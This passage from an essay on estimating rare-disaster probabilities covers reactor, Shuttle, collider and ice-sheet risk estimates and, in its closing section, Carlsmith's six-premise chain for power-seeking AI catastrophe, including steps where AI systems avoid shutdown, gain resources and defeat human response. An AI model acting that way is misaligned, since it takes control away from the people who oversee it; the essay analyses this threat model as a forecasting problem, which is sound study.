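The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. In a passage quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the NRC also said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

Defenders of the study thought Lewis had been too agnostic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's risk figures were probably 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. The company had worked on the original study and so was not a neutral judge, but it also thought the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a short paper in *Nuclear Technology*, found that the error bounds were not necessarily greatly understated, and that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate.

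### What 15,000 reactor-years can settle

The estimate was probably too low, at least for the world's reactors as a whole. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimated rate. Since the estimate is per reactor and three reactors melted at Fukushima, one could also count five core melts, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. The three at Fukushima were hardly independent, though, because the same tsunami disabled them all.

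But three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would have been a 4% chance of three or more accidents in that time. A standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the estimate. The observed rate of 1 in 5,000 is also within the study's own error factor of five, so the record does not prove that Lewis was right about the error bounds. It is strong evidence against much lower rates, though. If core melts happened once in 240,000 reactor-years, as a correction by a factor of 12 would imply, the chance of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 26,000.

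The comparison also depends on the reference class. Rasmussen's team analysed two American water-cooled plants, one in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a different design, and neither American plant stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis, as Fukushima did. If we count only American plants, one accident remains. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the risk was not constant over the 15,000 reactor-years.

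Benjamin and his co-authors try to defend the estimate by counting only the accidents that analysts of the time could have included. In their view, only Fukushima came from a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room's instruments did not give operators the information they needed, a problem the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions that the risk models of the time did not cover. Without those two accidents, the rate is 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction.

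This diagnosis is useful because it traces the error to the list of accidents, not to the failure rates of pumps. It is a weak defence, though, because almost any forecast does well after we remove the events it missed. Benjamin and colleagues also note that two of the accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which makes the early rate 1 in 2,000, ten times the estimate. This comparison overstates the error, because a count that stops soon after an accident tends to give too high a rate.

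None of this tests the study's figures for deaths. The team put the chance of an accident that quickly kills 1,000 people at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, and 15,000 reactor-years without such an accident would not be evidence for a chance that small.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's management gave the very low ones. He noted that a chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

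Earlier rocket flights provided a reference class. The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting people on the ground, had looked at nearly 2,900 of them and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Many of those rockets were new, so Feynman considered 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature design. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

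NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. Because the Shuttle did, they wrote in 1985, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. This attitude to numbers went further back. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former NASA head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

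For the main engines alone, the estimates varied almost as much.

| Source | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent consulting engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were also very confident, so this was not simply a dispute between honest engineers and deluded managers. Feynman made his own estimate from the engines' record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions, not counting the problems that NASA already knew about and had not solved.

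Feynman also criticized what people learned from near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the boosters on several flights. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which the ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. A new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam does not have a safety factor of three, because the design has failed and nobody knows how deep the next crack will be.

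Few subjective probabilities of rare disasters have been tested as clearly as those for the Shuttle. NASA lost two vehicles in 135 flights, *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The test was not entirely fair, however, because Feynman collected the engineers' figures after *Challenger*, when everyone knew that a Shuttle could be lost. An analysis made before the accident is better evidence that people could have known the risk. In a chart reproduced by Benjamin and colleagues, an analyst named Weatherwax put it at 1 in 35. Another early analysis, by Wiggins, gave 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the rocket record would have given somebody reading both in 1985 a good reason to prefer Weatherwax's estimate.

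NASA later concluded that even the engineers had been optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's latest risk model to the vehicle as it had been at different dates. The model gave a 1 in 12 chance of losing the vehicle and crew on the first flight, in 1981. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40% with the redesign after *Challenger*, then rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam and more debris began to strike the vehicle. The risk fell almost tenfold over the whole programme.

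Feynman admired the Shuttle's software more than any other part and praised its checks as being of the highest quality. But the NASA study put the chance that a software error would kill the crew during the first ascent at 1 in 600 (Orr 2015), which was higher than the risk that the managers had claimed for the whole vehicle.

If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed. The successes the managers had seen were therefore quite weak evidence of safety, and could not support an estimate as low as 1 in 100,000.

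The retrospective figure is also an estimate, made by analysts who knew how the two crews had died and could give those causes the weight that earlier analysts had not. Benjamin and his co-authors measured the effect of this hindsight by resetting the two risks to present-day values. They concluded that a detailed analysis just before *Challenger* would have found only about a fifth of the risk. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, said in an interview reproduced by collectSPACE that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair for the exact figure of 1 in 12, but the rocket record was enough to show at the time that 1 in 100,000 was wrong.

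New rockets generally do worse than the models predict. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that the models typically describe a mature vehicle, after its builders have found and removed many of the early faults. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the ratio of total early risk to the risk from known causes. It was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, 3 for the American Atlas and 1 for Delta, which reused parts of an older rocket and replaced the ones that had failed. An analyst can use such ratios as a base rate for errors in risk analyses, though most of these ratios come from rockets.

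### A calculation that may be wrong

Physicists have asked whether colliding particles at very high energy might destroy the Earth. A collision might create a small black hole that grows, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. It might also trigger a collapse of empty space to a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light.

The main reassurance is that cosmic rays constantly cause collisions at least as energetic on the Moon and elsewhere in space, and the Moon has survived. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would move fast and might pass through without reacting, while one made in a collider could be slow. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, physicists therefore estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would make in open space, how many of these would slow down and end up in new stars, and how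 many stars should then explode. They compared this with the number of stars that do explode and derived a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

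P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report provides only P(X|A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. A careful reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk of disaster would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

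or one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. If the disaster happened, the likeliest explanation would be an error in the report, not the billion-to-one accident that it described.

A risk estimate can be flawed in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its arithmetic. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954, expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's error was in the theory. He calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about the heat from radioactive decay. People make arithmetic errors even when they have good reason to be careful, and hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

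To estimate P(not A), Ord and his co-authors looked at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Since many flawed papers are never retracted, they treated the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. They also counted about 30 steps in the strangelet argument, where even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3%.

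These are sensible starting points, but a medical paper is a doubtful reference class for a safety argument that many physicists have tried to break. The definition of a flaw also matters. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found one in the collider's safety case after the collider had been running for five years. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival is not enough to show that collisions are safe. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, using evidence about when planets form, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the strangelet estimate.

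An argument can therefore be unsound and still have a true conclusion. An analyst who counts every slip as a flaw should use a high P(not A) and a low P(X|not A), while one who counts only fatal errors should use a low P(not A) and a high P(X|not A). Multiplying P(not A) from one approach by P(X|not A) from the other would give a meaningless result.

P(X|not A) is the harder input to estimate, because there is no record of how often disaster followed when a collider safety argument was wrong. One way to start is to ask what risk a physicist would have assigned before seeing the argument, but that question also concerns an unprecedented event, and there is even less evidence for answering it. The value chosen strongly affects the overall risk estimate. The table holds the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

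| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which was then about to start. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, with 6.5 billion people alive, the acceptable probability of disaster would be below about 1.5 in 10 million. That limit applies to the probability that the safety argument is seriously flawed multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They argued that nobody had given a good reason for thinking it was that low, though they did not claim that it was higher.

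A reader may object that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two worries cancel out. This works for pencils, but for colliders it leaves open how plausible a mechanism for disaster must be before it counts.

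They admit that their own argument may also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

The best protection against a flawed safety argument is a second argument that does not share its flaws. A safety analysis for the Geneva collider had three layers. First, several theories imply that small black holes evaporate. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that dense matter would stop. Third, if they also lost their charge, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would show that they grow too slowly to be dangerous. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and are independent,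 the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But arguments that rely on the same physics, or come from people with the same training, can fail together.

### Data, theory and judgement

The formula also applies to rockets, where past launches provide an estimate for at least one of the unknown inputs. Suppose a reader in 1985 had given NASA management's reasoning a 90% chance of being sound, and otherwise relied on the 1 in 50 failure rate for mature rockets. The total risk would have been 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1 in 500. This is about 200 times the official figure, even though the reader trusted management far too much.

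| Estimate | Failure data | Physical theory | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, 1 in 20,000 per year | Rates for parts, many from other industries | How fuel overheats and melts | Which accidents to include, and which failures share a cause |
| Shuttle, about 1 in 100 | Earlier rockets and engine tests | Some, for known faults | How much safer than an ordinary rocket |
| Shuttle, 1 in 100,000 | Little that supported the figure | Little | Nearly all of it |
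| Collider, under 2 in a billion per year | Counts of cosmic rays and exploding stars | Nearly all of it | Whether the argument is sound, and the risk if it is not |

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses the Shuttle to answer people who say that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack objective evidence. He points out that the Shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either, so the difference is one of degree. He is right that the engineers needed judgement, but the degree matters. They could compare their rocket with 2,900 others, and even a poor comparison would have put their estimate within a factor of ten or so of the truth. People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by multiplying judged probabilities for each step have no comparable record for most of the steps.

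More component data would not have corrected the main omissions in the reactor estimate, because an analyst cannot learn from pump failure rates that operators will misread their instruments. For the collider, better physics could lower the reported risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion, but the total in the worked example would still be one in a million. Over 99.9% of that total comes from two inputs that somebody had to judge. Each was 1 in 1,000, which is too small for an expert to judge on a probability wheel.

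## Ice-sheet collapse: weighting experts by test questions

In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test the kind of judgement that estimates like the collider's depend on. The analyst asks each expert some seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and uses the scores to decide how much weight to give the expert's other answers. Cooke called the method the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that classical statistics can test.

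Glaciologists have used expert judgments, weighted by performance on test questions, to estimate how far melting ice sheets will raise sea level. The ice on Greenland and Antarctica would raise it by about 65 metres if it all melted. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level, where a retreat, once started, might continue until a large part of the ice sheet had gone. Scientists have measured whole ice sheets only since 1992, nobody has observed such a collapse, and computer models do not yet predict it reliably.

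### The first panel

For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013), Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. The pooled answers gave a median ice-sheet contribution to sea level of 29 cm by 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm.

The experts said they had not looked at their earlier answers, so the second round tested repeatability. The two pooled distributions for the rate of sea-level rise in 2100 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.988. But the upper limit for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year, while its central estimate hardly changed. The part of the distribution that describes a collapse was therefore the least stable.

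Performance weighting substantially changed the panel's estimate of the probability that the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend rather than a natural fluctuation. With equal weights, the estimate was about 60% in both 2010 and 2012, but with performance weights it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. The performance weights were based on only four seed questions, fewer than Bamber and Aspinall would have liked.

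### From seed answers to a weight

The expert answers every question with three numbers, called quantiles. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. One seed question in the first survey was how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.

The three quantiles create four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Suppose that an expert answers ten seed questions and the true values fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 in the four intervals. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the statistic that measures the mismatch:

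2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where M is the number of seeds, sₖ is the observed share in interval k and pₖ is the expected share. For this expert it is

20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] = 20 × (0.555 − 0.243) ≈ 6.2.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A standard chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a score of about 0.10. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance alone would rarely produce such a mismatch. The chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with only ten seed questions, and counting all the possible outcomes gives about 0.06.

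An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also calculates an information score. It compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads the probability evenly over the whole range of plausible values:

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

where rₖ is the fraction of that range that interval k covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The score does not simply measure width. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, because they put a 45% chance on the narrow interval between 15 and 17.

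The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff, and scales the remaining products to add up to 1. The table uses a cutoff of 0.01 and invented experts, with the expert from the example in the first row.

| Seeds in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
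| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

With a cutoff, the model is a proper scoring rule in the long run, so experts can expect to receive the most weight by stating what they believe. The theory requires a cutoff but does not determine its value. Finally, the analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the question that nobody can yet answer.

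Differences between calibration scores can mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten seed questions, except that one had four medians exactly right. The expert with the exact medians scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such gaps, but the weights are proportional to the scores, so the less accurate expert would get about twice the weight.

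An expert's score also depends on the number of seeds. The expert in the worked example passed despite missing four out of ten with ranges that should have missed one. The petroleum engineers in Houston missed about as often in Capen's quiz. With the same shares over 20 seeds, the expert would score 0.006, below the cutoff. With only four seeds, as in the first ice-sheet study, an expert who missed two (one on each side) would score 0.25. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds.

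### Twenty-two experts and two temperatures

The second study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), used 16 seeds. The experts met in two workshops in 2018, 13 of them in Washington and nine near London. They considered two futures, in which warming since pre-industrial times reaches 2 °C or 5 °C in 2100 and then stops. Because the temperatures were fixed, the experts did not have to predict emissions or the climate's response to them.

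The experts gave quantiles for snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the sea, for each of three ice sheets at four dates in each future. They discussed the questions together but answered privately, which took six to eight hours. The next day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, though few did.

| Warming | Year | Median contribution | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
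| 2 °C | 2100 | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 2100 | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |
| 2 °C | 2200 | 72 cm | 5 to 231 cm |
| 5 °C | 2200 | 130 cm | 5 to 750 cm |

Adding the contributions from seawater expanding as it warms, mountain glaciers and water stored on land gives a median total sea-level rise of 1.11 metres by 2100 with 5 °C of warming, and a 5% chance of more than 2.38 metres. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had estimated a median ice-sheet contribution of 19 cm for a similar amount of warming, with a "likely" range of 6 to 35 cm. It gave no 95% value, so planners concerned with the worst cases had no IPCC figure to compare.

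The high totals come largely from Antarctica. Of the 67 cm expected on average by 2100 with 5 °C of warming, Greenland contributes 33 cm and West Antarctica 27 cm. In the highest tenth of outcomes, which average 194 cm, West Antarctica contributes 95 cm and Greenland 60 cm. A later analysis of the experts' reasons, *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022), identified floating ice shelves' support for the ice behind them as the main uncertainty in how Antarctic ice will flow this century.

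As with the reactor's pumps, shared causes can make several bad outcomes happen together. The analysts therefore asked questions such as: if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeds your 95% value, what is the chance that surface melt also exceeds its 95% value? The answer would be 5% if the processes were unrelated, but some experts gave much higher figures. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) reanalysed these answers in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. Including them raised the level with a 1% chance of being exceeded from 2 to about 2.6 metres, while the median fell slightly.

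### What the weights changed

Eight experts had calibration scores above the cutoff of 0.01, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. A cutoff of 0.399 would have given the pool its best score on the test questions but left only two experts. The team chose 0.01 to keep both workshops represented, which made the final ranges somewhat wider.

The weights had only a modest effect in the reanalysis by Kurowicka and colleagues. The table shows the contribution by 2100 with 5 °C of warming, assuming the processes are independent and excluding the rate at which the ice sheets lost ice in 2000–2010.

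| Weights | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46 cm | 0 to 173 cm |
| Performance | 48 cm | 2 to 148 cm |

In an earlier trial, in which nine experts considered 3 °C of warming, performance weights almost halved the median, from 58 to 31 cm. So an analyst cannot know in advance whether the weights will change the result much. Bamber and colleagues also sent the trial's totals to the 2018 panel in a briefing note, which may have anchored the experts' estimates.

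The two experts who together received more than half of the weight expected average contributions from the ice sheets of 79 cm and 43 cm. Among all eight experts, the 95% values ranged from just under 1 metre to 2.1 metres. All eight had passed the test, so the seed questions did not resolve the disagreement about how large the contribution could be, which matters most to someone building a sea wall.

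A good score also doesn't guarantee that an expert has understood the question. During the second workshop the team noticed that "discharge" could mean either all the ice that flows off the land or only the part that raises the sea, which is smaller because ice that sits below sea level already displaces some water. Four of the 22 experts had used the first meaning, and one of them had a high calibration score and a large weight. The team used an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's answers. A stricter version of the SRI interviewers' clairvoyant test might have revealed the ambiguity before anyone answered.

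### Whether performance weights work

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts from older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Only about 7% of 222 pooled distributions, a third of which used equal weights, scored that low. Much of the improvement therefore comes from pooling itself rather than from the choice of weights.

They also compared performance weights with equal weights in 63 studies that used at least ten seeds. Performance weights were clearly better calibrated in 51% of the studies and equal weights in 8%, with no clear difference in the rest. The performance-weighted pools were also more informative in the vast majority of studies. However, they scored the pools on the same seeds used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting.

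A fairer test uses some of the seeds to set the weights and the others to score the weighted combination. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) did this with every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies. With 16 seeds, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight for setting the weights. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) cites the 2014 results as evidence that performance weights also do better on questions that weren't used to set them.

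This is the best evidence for the method, but it has limits. The tests score results by the product of calibration and information, which is also the measure that sets the weights. Equal weights tend to give wide ranges, which lose points for information, but someone who most fears missing a disaster may prefer a range that is too wide. Many of the published evaluations also come from Cooke and his co-workers.

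Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that only experiments can show whether unequal weights are useful. Their objection has some force, because clients commissioned the 62 studies and the analysts chose their own experts and test questions. Hanea and Nane reply with Cooke's challenge that anyone who accepts his principles for a rational consensus but rejects the method should say which further principle it breaks. They know of nobody who has done so. This argument about principles does not replace the experiments.

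Another dispute concerned how to combine the answers. Two critics of the first ice-sheet study had built a "consensus" distribution that, according to the 2016 commentary, amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 20, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 80 and 100. Averaging the quantiles gives a 90% range of 40 to 60, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both experts' ranges as possibilities. The quantile averages failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies with seed questions.

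There is also some evidence that different panels reach similar results. For a European study of nuclear accidents, authorities in Brussels required two teams to recruit separate experts and follow the same procedure. Bamber and colleagues report that the two teams' results converged strongly.

### What seeds cannot test

The classical model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target question. The best seeds ask for predictions in the same field that can be checked soon after the interview. Questions about past events in a neighbouring field are a last resort. But every seed needs an answer that can be checked, so none can be about a collapse that nobody has observed.

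Suppose two glaciologists give identical answers to all 16 seeds, but only one believes that tall ice cliffs will crumble in a much warmer world. They will get the same weight, and their scores won't show who is right. The seeds can show whether an expert habitually gives ranges that are too narrow, which is useful because most experts do. But if the whole field has overlooked a mechanism, as the reactor analysts overlooked what operators might do, everyone can pass the test and still be wrong. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* similarly argues that it is hard to calibrate experts on things that have never happened and depend on poorly understood processes. The same doubt applies to using near-term accuracy to judge people who forecast AI risk.

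Skill may not carry over between types of question either. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The second ice-sheet study used seed questions that tested only quantiles, but it also applied the resulting weights to the experts' answers about extremes that occur together. Those answers had a large effect on the probability of the highest totals.

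No practical set of seed questions can test how well experts are calibrated on very small probabilities. With 16 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect 0.8 true values to fall above the expert's 95% quantiles. If the expert instead gave values with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, it would take 1,000 questions to expect one true value above them.

The software also needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution beyond the experts' 95% values. For each quantity, it usually takes the full span of the panel's answers, extends it by 10% at both ends, and assumes that the true value can't fall outside that range. If the answers run from 0 to 200 cm, the pooled distribution gives a rise of 230 cm zero probability, although no expert said it was impossible. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* compares three ways of turning experts'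 answers about Antarctica into full distributions and finds that the choice of method affects the results considerably, especially for extreme outcomes. For this reason, Le Cozannet and colleagues have argued that no single distribution can represent what experts know about sea level, because too many distributions are consistent with it.

The standard model scores experts' estimates of quantities, which is a further problem when the question is whether a catastrophe will happen. Cooke proposed a version for the probabilities of events, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions.

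### Agreement, or a second private answer

Other methods don't weight experts by their answers to seed questions. In the Sheffield method, a facilitator leads the experts through a discussion until they agree on one distribution. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), the experts study the question and answer it privately, discuss their differences, and then privately answer again. An analyst uses a formula to combine the second answers. A later study applied IDEA to cyberattacks that use AI.

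Suppose three engineers put the chance of a serious accident at a new chemical plant at 1%, 5% and 30%. During the discussion, the third learns that the design includes a relief valve, which the first two already knew about. With IDEA, they might then answer 2%, 5% and 15%, and the analyst would report the average, about 7%. With the Sheffield method, they would have to agree on one answer, though later versions of the method allow an average if they can't. The classical model would combine their private answers, weighting each engineer by their performance on the seed questions.

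Discussion can correct misunderstandings that weighting cannot, such as this one or the confusion over discharge. But it can also lead people to copy a confident colleague, the habit that worried Keynes. In Resources' *Iceman Cometh*, Cooke argues that people who have to agree will concentrate on likely outcomes because unlikely ones are harder to agree on. He is criticizing the IPCC, and his objection applies less to the Sheffield method, where the facilitator asks for a full distribution. IDEA keeps the final answers private, which should reduce the pressure to conform.

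Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, know of no experiment large enough to show which of the three methods works best. They also report that credentials and recommendations from colleagues do not predict how well people judge uncertain facts, so an analyst without seed questions cannot simply rely on the most eminent experts. For the probability of a unique event, they recommend asking for a lower and an upper bound before the best estimate, to make experts think of reasons they might be wrong. They would then use only the best estimate in the calculation, because the bounds on a one-off probability have no clear meaning. They think it is sensible to expect the bounds to improve the estimate, but say that nobody has tested this enough.

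## Breaking an AI catastrophe into steps

An analyst can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by asking people for it directly, or by asking how likely each step towards the catastrophe is and multiplying the answers. The reactor analysts also multiplied probabilities along their event trees, but for AI, people have to use judgment to estimate almost every probability.

### Six premises

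The best-known chain comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans based on an accurate understanding of what power over people would make possible. He called them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

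| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
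| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for premise 5 is therefore the chance that humanity loses control altogether once AI systems have done about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises.

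In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note includes no new figures for the premises, but earlier arrival of the technology cannot account for the whole rise, because even if premise 1 were certain, his original figures for the other five would multiply to only 7.9%. Both estimates predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither shows what he would estimate today.

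Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* multiplies each reviewer's probabilities together and gives a median product of 9.15%, though the products varied dramatically. In a curve fitted to the reviewers' answers, about a tenth of the distribution lies above 17% and a twentieth above 27%. A few reviewers have no product because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem.

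### More steps, lower numbers

Small disagreements about each premise can produce a large disagreement about the final probability. Raising the first five of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering them by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether premise 3 should get 30%, 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on what he had been thinking about.

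The number of steps also affects the estimate. Suppose an analyst splits premise 5 into four steps, in which the AI systems avoid being shut down, gain resources, defeat the human response and then keep control permanently. To preserve the original 40%, the four answers have to average about 80%. Someone who finds 80% a little high and answers 70% each time gets 24% for the premise, which lowers the overall estimate from 5.1% to 3.1%. The estimate drops because this person was slightly too cautious four times instead of once, not because they learned anything new about AI.

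Breaking an event into steps can go badly wrong, as one political forecast shows. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, by listing six stages Trump would have to survive and putting each at 50%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't discredit the method, but 50% is hard to defend for the sixth stage, because a candidate who has already survived five is probably stronger than people thought at the start.

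Yudkowsky, who made the bet with Caplan about the end of the world, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discussed it as a danger to his own argument. He thought he might not have properly imagined a world in which the earlier premises were true, and that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. He also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound.

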